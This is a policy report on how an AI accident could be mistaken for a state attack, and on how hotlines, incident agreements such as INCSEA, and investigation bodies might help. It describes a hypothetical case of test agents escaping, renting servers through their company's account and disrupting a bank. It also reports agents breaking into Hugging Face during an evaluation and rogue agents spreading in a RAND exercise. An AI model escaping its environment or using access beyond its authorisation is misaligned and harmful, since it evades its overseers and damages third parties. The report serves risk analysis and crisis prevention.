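# Hotlines, incident agreements and joint investigation bodies for AI emergencies

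## How an AI accident can be mistaken for a state's attack

Governments use hotlines, incident agreements and investigation bodies to try to keep an accident, or an attack by somebody else, from starting a conflict between them. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1972 they agreed on rules for encounters between their navies at sea. More recently, a team at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has named those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Researchers and governments are now working out whether similar arrangements could help in emergencies caused by AI systems, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents.

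One danger is misattribution, which means blaming the wrong actor. An AI system might act on its own and do damage in another country. That country's government could then trace the damage to the state where a company built the system, or where the system ran, and wrongly conclude that this state had attacked it.

An AI incident is a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens serious harm. This definition follows *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal by Karson and Koh from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The proposal limits the term to events that endanger life or property and call for an urgent, large-scale response, which excludes slow problems such as a model's gradual decline in performance. Loss of control is a narrower term for cases where an AI system acts outside what its developer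 or operator intends and they cannot promptly stop it. A criminal who uses an AI system to attack a hospital causes an AI incident without any loss of control.

Agents, AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, matter most here. *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (Rickli and Knappe, 2026) lists ordinary technical reasons why an agent may start to do harm outside human control: overly broad or outdated permissions, too little monitoring, unforeseen interactions between agents, and unnoticed manipulation by outsiders. An attack can even begin during a test, as in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

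### An invented case: the Shanghai bank

In this invented case, a US company is testing a group of AI agents. The agents leave their test environment, rent servers in Singapore through the company's account, and use them to disrupt payments at a bank in Shanghai. No US official ordered the operation or knew of it. Time is counted from when the payments begin to fail.

| Hour | Event | What Beijing knows | What Washington knows |
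|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Payments at the bank begin to fail | Something is wrong, cause unknown | Nothing |
| 6 | Chinese responders trace the traffic through Singapore to a US company's account | The trail leads to a US company | Nothing |
| 10 | The company understands that its own agents are at work | No change | Nothing |
| 14 | The US government learns of it | No change, unless somebody tells Beijing | What the company has told it |

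For eight hours, Chinese officials hold evidence against an American company while the US government knows nothing of the incident. If Beijing called at hour 8, an official in Washington would truthfully say that the United States had no part in any such operation and knew of none. Six hours later, the same official would have to call back and explain that runaway software was responsible. Chinese officials who had heard both accounts could understandably take the second for a cover story.

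### Why the evidence points to a government

Investigators of a cyber operation examine the malicious code, the servers that controlled it, the domains and addresses it used and its traffic patterns. Kastelic (2022), in *Non-Escalatory Attribution of International Cyber Incidents*, a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes these methods along with softer clues, such as who gained from the operation and its makers' use or misuse of language, keyboard layout and working hours. Kastelic also lists ways such clues can mislead, including hijacked machines, chains of proxies and false flags, where an attacker plants signs of somebody else's work.

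In the Shanghai case, the trail correctly leads to a US company, and nobody has planted any evidence. The mistake would be to conclude from this that the US government was responsible.

An analyst in Beijing who found an American company's AI agents inside a Chinese bank could reasonably suspect the US government. The analyst would know that states use commercial AI for intrusions. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, in which AI agents carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical operations against some 30 targets. The analyst would also know that the Pentagon announced partnerships with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in 2025. The agents would be using the same techniques as intelligence agencies, because only a limited number of techniques work against a well-defended network. They would also have stolen no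 money, which makes a criminal gang less likely.

The softer clues help little. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper about detecting loss of control from public sources, points out that an escaped agent has no ideology, associates or communications network for an investigator to trace. The paper does identify one substitute, the agent's lineage, which consists of the laboratory that built it, its training and the setting in which it ran. Investigators can follow this lineage early on, but it becomes harder to trace as the agent acquires its own infrastructure. The Shanghai responders are lucky, since the agents were still using the company's account at hour 6. If the agents had moved to machines they had broken into, the trail might have ended with an unrelated person in a third country.

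Even good records show the victim only one side of the event. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), the owner of a system probed by an attack agent has a record of the requests but cannot see the deployment behind them. That passage is about agents that malicious operators send out on purpose. But a log of requests looks much the same if the agent strayed by accident, so the bank would struggle to tell from its log whether anyone had meant to attack it.

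A denial does not settle the matter either, because a guilty government would issue one too. As a made-up example, suppose that Chinese analysts think it 60 per cent likely that Washington ordered the operation, and that a guilty government would deny it 95 times in 100 and an innocent one 99 times in 100. A denial should then lower their estimate only to 59 per cent. To lower it further, Washington would have to offer something that a guilty government could not easily fake. The best candidate is the company's internal records of the test, and Americans hold those.

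### Technical, legal and political attribution

"Attribution" can refer to three different acts, which are often confused. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by Chinese and European lawyers, distinguishes them. Technical attribution establishes who or what caused an act, including its origin, its methods and the machines involved. Legal attribution treats the act as the act of a state, which must answer for it under international law. Political attribution is a government's declaration that a certain state was responsible, often based on intelligence or an assessment of the other side's interests.

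A government can make the political declaration without finishing the other two. States have no obligation to make public the basis for an attribution, according to Canada's published position, one of the national statements collected by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn. An accused government may therefore have to answer a charge without seeing the evidence for it.

The victim's lawful responses depend on which kind of attribution it has. Countermeasures are normally unlawful acts that a state may take to make another state stop a wrong and repair it. Chen and colleagues hold that political attribution alone cannot justify them. Kastelic adds that if the victim has picked the wrong state, its countermeasures themselves breach international law. Retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful steps such as sanctions or breaking off diplomatic ties, requires no legal attribution,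 so a government that is merely convinced of another state's responsibility can still do considerable damage to the relationship. Kastelic also considers a victim that treats a cyber operation as an armed attack and strikes the wrong state in self-defence, which could bring a forcible reply and, for an operation of sufficient scale, conceivably a nuclear one. A bank's payments failing for some hours would fall far short of that scenario, though an outage in a military network during a crisis would be closer.

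For operations that an AI system starts, *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) divides the problem further into three questions that investigators should ask: whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment. Answering one does not answer the others. At hour 6 the Chinese responders have a fair idea whose system it was, but they do not know that the company had deployed the agents only in a test, or that no one had commanded an attack on a bank. A government used to human hackers might not think to ask about either, because a human intruder usually has an employer or a motive.

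Kastelic finds that attribution can go wrong at every stage. Investigators may be fooled by a false flag, politicians may decide before a long inquiry is over, and lawyers may assume that an operation from a state's territory is that state's operation. The UN's group of governmental experts warned against this last assumption in 2021, saying that origin in a state's territory or infrastructure "may be insufficient in itself" to attribute an activity to the state. According to the *Tallinn Manual*, a guide by legal experts to the law on cyber operations, even origin in a government's own network is "usually insufficient evidence" for attribution (cited in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*), and the Singapore servers do not belong to a government.

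### When a state answers for private conduct

The International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, set out the rules for legally attributing conduct to a state in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Courts and governments widely treat these rules as customary law. A state is responsible for its own organs, even when they exceed their orders, and for bodies its law gives governmental powers. It is responsible for other private actors only in special cases, chiefly when they act on its instructions or under its direction or control (article 8), or when it later acknowledges and adopts their conduct as its own (article 11).

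States and scholars disagree about how much control article 8 requires. Most who have taken a position follow the International Court of Justice, which in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) required effective control over the specific operation. A minority prefers the looser test of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, which requires only that a state support an organised group and help plan its activities. Chen and colleagues think it is too early to say that the looser test has become law for cyber operations. They add that sheltering hackers, paying them, giving them tools or tolerating what they do is not enough under article 8.

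Under these rules, the disruption in Shanghai does not count as an act of the United States. It probably would if a US intelligence agency had been running the same test, because a state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their authority. The traffic reaching the bank could be identical in both cases. It is also unclear how well the rules fit software. Article 8 refers to persons and groups of persons, and Chen and colleagues note that AI systems that run with little human intervention obscure the human agency that state responsibility has traditionally required.

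Failing to prevent harm is a separate wrong from causing it. When a crowd seizes an embassy, the host state is not responsible for the crowd's actions, but it is responsible if it failed to protect the building or to retake it. States increasingly accept that a comparable duty to take reasonable precautions applies to cyber operations. Until hour 14, China could argue only that the United States should have supervised its AI companies better. From hour 14, the US government knows that agents under an American company's account are harming a foreign bank, so it can also be held responsible for how it responds. Singapore is in a similar position once somebody tells it about the servers. Washington would also have to be careful about how it protected the company. Chen and colleagues report a suggestion that a state may adopt a private operation as its own by using its cyber capabilities to shield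 the operation from those trying to stop it.

The Chinese and European members of that research group disagreed about who has to prove all this. The Chinese lawyers would generally place the burden of producing evidence on the victim state, even in a bilateral dispute with no court involved. Their European colleagues expect an accuser to substantiate its claim but would keep the burden of proof, in the technical sense, for formal dispute settlement. In practice the injured state usually investigates, but after an AI accident the developer is likely to hold the records that would clear the accused state.

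### What each kind of tool supplies

A hotline is a standing direct line between governments, by text or voice, for use in a crisis. Governments can use it to ask questions as well as to explain themselves. If Beijing had sent the account details to Washington at hour 6, American officials could have called the company then, and perhaps spared everyone most of the next eight hours. The law also gives states a reason to call, since a state that means to take countermeasures must normally first call on the other side to stop. Kastelic recommends talking to all the states involved before any reaction, so that the accused can offer evidence in rebuttal. Karson and Koh, who wrote before the September agreement, saw the lack of a dedicated line for AI incidents as a source of misinterpretation and escalation. They would limit such a line to factual, technical information and keep attribution out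 of it. That seems sensible, but the government receiving the information would still be relying on the suspect's own account.

An incident agreement applies earlier. It sets rules of conduct, duties to notify other governments that an incident has happened or is under way, or both, so that accidents are less easily taken for attacks. In the Shanghai case, an agreement might require each government to warn the other within a fixed time, and to make its AI companies report to it quickly enough to meet that deadline. The obvious aim would be to shorten the four hours between the company's discovery and the government's. Such an agreement is one form of confidence-building measure, a step that makes a state's actions easier to interpret without limiting its arms or capabilities.

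An investigation body is a team with a mandate to establish the facts and, in some cases, to name who was responsible. It supplies facts that neither side controls. In the bank case, the damaged systems are in Shanghai, the rented servers in Singapore and the records of the test in the United States. Neither Beijing nor Washington can gather all the evidence alone, and each would suspect whatever the other chose to hand over. But Kastelic quotes a warning from the security firm Kaspersky that identifying and profiling the attackers behind a targeted operation can take years, and Chinese officials would want to know what to think by the end of the first day.

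## Judging who is responsible in the first days

Most evidence on how a government would handle those first days comes from exercises in which officials and analysts play cabinet members in an invented crisis.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

In 2025 RAND, a US research organisation, ran an exercise on a problem similar to the Shanghai case, with the United States as the victim. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs, each with different players. The players acted as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group of the National Security Council, and had to recommend a response to the president. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Each session lasted two hours and required no preparation.

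Fifty people took part. Seven were current or former principals and ten were current or former government staff, from bodies such as the Departments of War, State and the Treasury and the intelligence agencies. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. The makeup of the groups differed a good deal. The fourth consisted entirely of current and former officials, while nine of the twelve players in the third were junior analysts.

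In the first turn, the players learned that a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. An intelligence assessment reported similar attacks around the world. Nobody told the players who was behind the attack. In every run they argued about the likely culprit, and their preferred response depended on whom they suspected.

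| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agent spreading | Necessary partner |

The players thought these responses ruled each other out. The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking Beijing for close help with a runaway agent. They therefore looked for "no-regret" options, steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles.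 But the players said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses. That pressure would be strongest in the first days, when officials know least about the attacker.

Smith and colleagues summarise the discussions across all four runs but do not say how many players suspected China or what each group finally recommended in the first turn. It is therefore unclear whether any group would have acted against Beijing.

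The second turn was set about a week later. The players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, spread through networks worldwide and were taking over factories, for no known reason. In all four runs, the players turned to fighting the agents. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They also wanted to shut down vulnerable machines selectively, restore critical infrastructure from backups and find ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis.

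Players in every run considered international cooperation, including with China, vital at this point. They thought a back channel to Beijing on rogue AI agents, set up before any crisis, would help because both sides would already be familiar with the threat. One group added that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so governments would need another trusted way to talk.

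The players wanted this channel mainly to coordinate a response once they knew AI agents were responsible. Smith and colleagues do not mention anyone proposing to ask Beijing about the attack in the first turn, when China was still a suspect. A conversation then might have been more valuable. The attacks were worldwide, so Chinese officials might have been able to show that the same agents were damaging Chinese networks. A guilty government could have staged some damage, but doing so convincingly would have been harder than issuing a denial.

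The players in the exercise also wanted a quick way to trace an agent to its origin or owner, and a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack, but had neither. They noted that most AI expertise is in private companies and that the government would depend on the owners of the affected networks for information.

### When doubt slows the response

*A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, a September 2025 report by Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes three games about deadly cyberattacks on the United States. None involved a rogue AI system, but in two of them the players could not be sure who had attacked.

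Responsibility was most in doubt in the Russia game. A cyberattack had blacked out major cities in midwinter and indirectly caused a few deaths. One security firm blamed the Russian government with high confidence, another blamed activist hackers possibly based in Romania, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had not reached a conclusion. Some players wanted to accuse Moscow at once because they feared that waiting would fail to deter further attacks. One said they should be "willing to jump the gun". Others refused to act without firmer evidence and doubted that allies would support retaliation. When the organisers asked at the end whether the United States was at war with Russia, six players said yes and four said no.

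The disagreement delayed retaliation, though some forms of retaliation would have been slow anyway. A player with cyber expertise told the group that preparing a cyberattack on Russian infrastructure would probably take weeks. Investigators could use that time, unless the president chose a faster response, such as moving troops.

In the China game, US intelligence had only low confidence that a China-based group had poisoned Chicago's water supply. Harding and colleagues think the players questioned who was responsible less because China was blockading Taiwan at the time. Nine of the eleven players concluded that the United States was at war, although they did not seem to think that any one of the blockade, the disruption of military communications or the poisoning would have been enough. The same reasoning could badly mislead officials after an AI accident. If an escaped agent happened to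 disable an American port during a Taiwan crisis, they could easily mistake this for part of a Chinese plan.

In each of these games, the suspected state had carried out the attack, so players were never penalised for blaming it too soon. RAND's scenario was a better test of misattribution, because uncontrolled agents turned out to be responsible.

The CSIS players also did not raise the question of intent themselves, and when the organisers asked about it, most said it did not matter. One argued that the government had to deal with results. That position is defensible when a state has clearly attacked. After a loss of control, however, lack of intent is mainly what distinguishes an accident from an act of aggression, so the RAND players were right to want a way to establish whether the harm was intended.

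In *Defense through Offense*, testimony to a House subcommittee, Harding (2026) proposes that the United States announce it will assume destructive intent behind any cyberattack on critical infrastructure and respond accordingly. Harding's aim is deterrence, and the testimony distinguishes crime from hostile activity by states. But the announcement would not deter an escaped AI agent, and it could commit Washington to punishing a foreign government for an accident.

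However, a government that always waited for certainty would give a real attacker more time to act before it responded. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise that CSIS ran with members of Congress in July 2026, in which an AI agent played Beijing during a Taiwan crisis. The agent concentrated its first attacks on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days. The players knew who their opponent was, so the exercise did not test attribution, but it illustrates what an attacker could gain from a few days of confusion, when American forces need those ports and leaders are still working out whether an attack has begun.

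### European officials and their own AI company

Exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France put officials in a position closer to Washington's in the Shanghai case, because their own government had backed the AI system causing the harm. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on one session in each country, with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as cabinet members. RAND Europe developed the sessions with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model with public funding, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival model appeared with similar capabilities and few safeguards. It was open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run it, so the government could no longer work through a single developer.

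The officials knew from the scenario that the attackers were criminals, but they had no agreed threshold for when a run of AI-enabled attacks becomes a national crisis. They spent time debating whether they faced one when they could have been responding. They also had no reliable way to assess the model themselves, so they depended on what its developer chose to disclose. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting a failure of their own oversight. A real government in this position might well be slow to tell a foreign victim what it knew.

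The officials also discussed whether to share threat intelligence only with a few trusted partners or more widely, including with potential adversaries. The American players in RAND's second turn had found it easier to favour cooperation with China, perhaps because they faced a common enemy and had no national company to protect. A government in the Shanghai case would have a company to protect, and telling Beijing the truth would expose that company.

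### What exercises can and cannot show

Exercises are useful for finding options and gaps that planners have missed, even if the scenario never occurs. The RAND players identified defensive steps that did not depend on who was responsible, and the European officials found they had no threshold for declaring a crisis.

The games are much weaker evidence of what leaders would do. Players do not live with the consequences of a war, and a two-hour session leaves out most of the advice, intelligence and foreign phone calls that would reach a president over a week. American governments have been restrained in responding to disruptive cyber operations, which Kaminska (2021) attributes to a desire to avoid risk in an uncertain environment. Some of the CSIS players were less cautious, though the attacks they faced were also deadlier than most real ones.

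Exercises also cannot measure how often officials would blame the wrong state, because the scenario's writers decide who is guilty and how misleading the clues are. Harding and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions from three games. They would like to run 30 to 40, varying the casualties, the strength of the adversary and the certainty of attribution to separate the effects of each. RAND is considering runs in which players can attribute the attack quickly. Comparing those with the original four would give some idea of how much decisions change when attribution improves. The RAND and CSIS players were on the American side, so their choices are weak evidence of how officials in Beijing would judge an attack by American software.

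### Who makes the first accusation

In a real incident, the first public accusation may come from a company. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, disclosed the September 2025 espionage campaign on 13 November, about two months after detecting it. Its announcement, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributed the campaign "with high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. By then the company had spent ten days mapping the operation, banned the accounts involved and notified the authorities and affected organisations.

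Anthropic's full report explains at length how the attackers used Claude but gives no technical grounds for connecting them to the Chinese state. *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, notes that the report also omits the targets' names. Outsiders therefore could not ask the victims what they had seen. Anthropic also published no indicators of compromise, which are details such as the attackers' tools and computers that other organisations can look for in their own records. Investigators usually include these when they publish a report on an intrusion, according to the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*.

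Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, explained some of the reasoning in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets matched what China's Ministry of State Security would probably want. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence that could not be made public, and that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with organisations it had agreements with.

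The overlap in infrastructure is probably the strongest of these points, but outsiders cannot check it. Working hours are easy to fake, and they are informative only when people are running the campaign. An AI agent acting outside human control would not follow a working day. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it was odd for a Chinese state group to choose a major American model when it could have built something private, and suggested that the hackers might have wanted attention. Anthropic may still have been right, since its access to the accounts and logs gave it a better view than almost anyone else. But a foreign government could not have used the published report to test the accusation.

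China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Lin Jian, was asked about the report the next day. Lin was unfamiliar with the details but dismissed such accusations as groundless and lacking evidence, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025). Lin said that China opposes hacking and rejects "smears under the pretext of cybersecurity", but did not ask to see Anthropic's evidence or offer to look into the claim.

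American politicians quickly took up Anthropic's accusation. On 26 November, 13 days after the company published its assessment, three Republican chairmen in the House of Representatives asked it to testify about the campaign. The headline of their press release, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), called the campaign a "PRC Cyber Operation", attributing it to the People's Republic of China. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues hacking campaigns, described it more cautiously as having a "likely China nexus".

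A similar sequence followed in 2026 over distillation, the practice of training one AI model on the outputs of another. Anthropic complained to US lawmakers that three Chinese companies had generated more than 16 million interactions with Claude, according to The Next Web's *China accuses the US of ‘AI hegemonism’ and threatens countermeasures*. In September the FBI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of distilling American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (AP, 2026). Beijing rejected the charge. Legal attribution normally requires instructions or control, which is much more than awareness, but readers of a headline could easily miss the difference.

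Chinese authorities also make accusations without publishing evidence. In October 2025, the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of attacking China's national time centre with 42 types of cyber weapon. The ministry said it had evidence but did not include it in its post, according to Fortune (2025).

A company's account of an AI accident would need even more scrutiny. In the espionage case, Anthropic was reporting other people's misuse of its product. A developer whose own agents had escaped would have a strong interest in finding that foreign hackers had taken control of them, and its government might want to believe it.

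### Before naming a state

The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, lists three things to weigh before responding to a state-sponsored cyber incident: how confident the intelligence agencies are about who was responsible, how much harm the incident did, and what means of response are available. The list is meant for incidents already assumed to have a state sponsor. When AI agents have carried out an attack, officials should first settle whether any government directed it.

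At hour 6 in the Shanghai case, Chinese officials could list what other evidence they would expect if Washington had ordered the attack, and what they would expect if the agents had escaped from a test. They could then ask for the company's records before publicly accusing anyone. Their own specialists should examine the raw records, since a summary from the company would reflect its interests. Researchers have also proposed shared bodies to do this work, but such a body could help Beijing on the first day only if it already existed.

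Officials should also ask how much of their suspicion comes from the political situation. During a crisis over Taiwan, for example, they may suspect an attack when the same logs would have led them to suspect an accident in a quiet month. The crisis is still relevant, because it gives a hostile government a motive, but it also makes people more likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

How sure officials need to be depends on what they mean to do. Suppose that accusing an innocent government would do nine units of damage, and that waiting another day to accuse a guilty one would do one unit. Accusing now makes sense only if officials are more than 90 per cent sure. If waiting would also do nine units of damage, because another deadly attack was likely and an accusation might prevent it, they would need to be only more than 50 per cent sure. Isolating a suspect server does little harm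 if the suspicion is wrong, so it requires much less confidence than either accusation.

The wording of a first statement can also leave a government room to back down. Some players in the CSIS Russia game wanted that room in case the attacker turned out to be a criminal group. Beijing could do the same at hour 6 by saying that the attack came through an American company's account and asking Washington to explain it. That statement would be true whether or not anyone in the US government had ordered the attack.

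## Agreeing rules of conduct in advance: the Incidents at Sea Agreement

Beijing's choice at hour 6 would be easier if the two governments had already agreed what each should do when something goes wrong. The best-known model for such an agreement is the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, usually called INCSEA. It addressed a narrower uncertainty than the one in the Shanghai case. An American captain in the 1960s could see that an approaching warship was Soviet, but could not tell whether its crew meant to attack or only to intimidate.

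### Collisions and mock attacks

In the decade before the agreement, Soviet and American crews flew low over each other's ships, rehearsed attacks on them and sometimes bumped them on purpose, which sailors call shouldering. On 25 May 1968, a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes of the carrier USS Essex in the Norwegian Sea, then crashed while attempting another, killing everyone on the plane. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, also describes how the destroyer USS Walker collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan while trying to keep them from disrupting flights from another carrier.

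Incidents in the air had killed more people, with more than 200 American airmen lost by one account, but both governments came to worry more about ships. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012), a study for the US National Defense University, explains why. An air incident usually involved a few aircraft whose pilots were under the direct command of ground controllers. At sea, large forces operated close together. The Soviet exercise Okean in 1970, for example, involved over 200 ships. A collision could draw in neighbouring ships before leaders in either capital had control of events.

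The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Redden and Saunders think fear of escalation was probably the main motive. Détente, the easing of Cold War tension, also helped. So did the fact that Soviet ships and aircraft were now collecting intelligence off American coasts, where they were as exposed to harassment as American ones were near the Soviet Union. A Soviet interpreter privately gave the Americans another reason: naval leaders in Moscow doubted the maturity and ship-handling of some of their young captains.

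Naval staffs negotiated the agreement in two nine-day sessions, well away from political attention, according to Smith's *Incidents-at-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. US Navy Secretary John Warner and Soviet Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed it in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

### What INCSEA requires

Ships of the two navies must stay "well clear" of each other to avoid risk of collision, and must not hinder the other side's formations. Surveillance ships may follow their targets but must keep a safe distance and avoid "embarrassing or endangering" them.

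Crews must not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, launch objects towards those ships, or shine lights at their bridges. Pilots must approach with caution, and must not practise attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them. These clauses let spying continue while forbidding actions that add little to it but look like the start of a battle.

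Ships in sight of each other must use international or agreed signals to show what they are doing, such as preparing to launch aircraft or exercising with submerged submarines. Each side also gives sailors and pilots notice, normally three to five days ahead, of any planned activity that could endanger them.

After a collision or other damaging incident, the navies exchange information through attachés, the officers posted to each other's capitals. Delegations meet at least once a year to review the agreement. Raynova (2016) describes these clauses in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, along with one that created a committee to study fixed minimum distances. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Soviet side had accepted general rules instead of fixed distances. General rules leave more to judgement, so the two navies had to keep working out together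 what "well clear" meant.

The first follow-up talks produced a protocol in May 1973, in which each side promised not to make mock attacks on the other's non-military ships. INCSEA still has gaps. It does not apply in territorial waters, sets no penalties, and has no rules for submerged submarines that follow each other. According to Smith, the United States insisted on leaving out rules for submarines. Such rules would presumably have made it harder for American submarines to stay hidden. Submarines that follow each other risk colliding, as an American and a Russian submarine did off Murmansk in February 1992.

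### Whether the agreement worked

Pedrozo reports figures from the retired American admiral Eric McVadon showing that incidents had fallen from 100 a year to 40 two years after INCSEA took effect. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) also describes a substantial drop over the first decade. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called INCSEA a "quiet success" in a 1985 article. Citing that article, *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, concludes that INCSEA made collisions and near-collisions fewer and less severe but did not end them.

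The counts alone do not prove that the agreement caused the fall. Incidents also dropped sharply from late 1968 through 1969, before there was an agreement, and rose again in 1970. If the years just before 1972 were unusually bad, some improvement was likely anyway. Détente may have made captains on both sides more careful, or changes in deployments may have brought the fleets together less often. The number of incidents per encounter would help separate these explanations, but the yearly totals do not include it.

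Counts also depend on what crews report. The U.S. Navy complained in a message to its sailors that they were underreporting incidents with Russian forces, which left it with incomplete information for the yearly talks.

Better evidence comes from periods when relations were bad. During the Yom Kippur War of 1973, nearly 150 Soviet and American warships were in the eastern Mediterranean supporting opposing sides, and Pedrozo notes that no serious incident occurred between them. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans complained that Soviet ships and aircraft had repeatedly broken the rules around the USS Harlan County, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts that officials in Washington considered postponing that year's review. A legal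 adviser argued that the review was the place to seek redress for violations, and the delegation went to Moscow two weeks later. The Americans declined the more lavish entertainment there, while their hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

The reviews changed what crews did. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next meeting "and those practices stopped". After the Soviets complained about how American pilots joined up with their bombers, the US Navy changed its procedures. In 1985, according to the Federation of American Scientists, Lehman said incidents were still far less frequent than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Détente had long ended by then, so it can hardly explain the lower frequency, although a change in deployments might.

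Zhang's *Beyond Competition* is more sceptical, arguing that INCSEA changed the form of the confrontation without easing the tension behind it. That is probably right, but the reviews did not depend on good relations. The U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) records that the two navies were still holding them in July 2018, four years after Russia annexed Crimea.

### Two collisions in the Black Sea

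On 12 February 1988, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped the American cruiser Yorktown and destroyer Caron in Soviet territorial waters off Crimea. The United States claimed a right of innocent passage, which lets a foreign ship pass through without permission if it does no harm, but the Soviet Union rejected the claim.

CNAS counts Soviet shouldering in the 1980s as a violation of INCSEA, but this collision took place in waters the agreement did not cover. More detailed rules for the high seas would not have prevented it, because the Soviet captains were enforcing their government's view of the law. The two governments dealt with their disagreement over the law in a 1989 joint statement on innocent passage.

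In March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel near an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then collided with it. The drone crashed in international waters. INCSEA defines aircraft as manned ones, so it did not cover the fighter's manoeuvres. According to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident*, they would have broken the agreement if the Reaper had carried a crew. An amendment could extend the agreement to drones, though CNAS doubts that any such measure would have stopped a pilot whose government wanted to interfere with the drone. The change would at least have given the Americans a clear breach to raise at the next review.

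In both cases each government knew at once whose forces had been involved. After an AI accident a government might not know this, so the rules would also have to help it identify who was involved.

### Why the US–China agreements produced less

The United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) in January 1998. It set up regular talks between the two militaries on safety at sea, but it lacks INCSEA's detailed rules. Redden and Saunders found that the American delegation hoped to work out procedures for encounters between ships and aircraft, while the Chinese delegation wanted to discuss broader political and military issues.

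In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles off Hainan. The Chinese pilot was lost at sea, and the damaged EP-3 landed on the island, where China held its crew for 11 days. Five months later, the two sides held a special meeting under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) to discuss the recent incidents.

The United States and China went further in two memoranda in 2014. In one, they agreed to notify each other of major military activities. The other set rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air, drawing on the international collision regulations and on a code that Pacific navies had adopted that year. These rules supplied much of what the MMCA lacked, but dangerous encounters continued. CNAS cites a near-collision in 2018 and a Chinese warship's unsafe pass near an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait in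 2023.

Vague drafting therefore cannot be the main explanation. Redden and Saunders had argued in 2012 that the existing rules were already good enough and that China broke them selectively and deliberately. Beijing objects to American surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast, and harassment makes that surveillance riskier. A rule that made encounters safe would have removed this pressure. The Soviet Union had wanted safe encounters because its own ships were spying off American coasts, which China was doing much less in 2012.

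An agreement between navies would also not have covered many of the vessels involved. Pedrozo, who took part in the MMCA negotiations as a Pentagon adviser, writes that Chinese maritime and fisheries agencies carried out most of the harassment between 2005 and 2009. In March 2009, two Chinese cargo ships working with government vessels tried to snag the cable that the surveillance ship USNS Impeccable was towing, then stopped in front of the ship and forced it to make an emergency halt. Pedrozo concluded that the United States should not seek an INCSEA with China.

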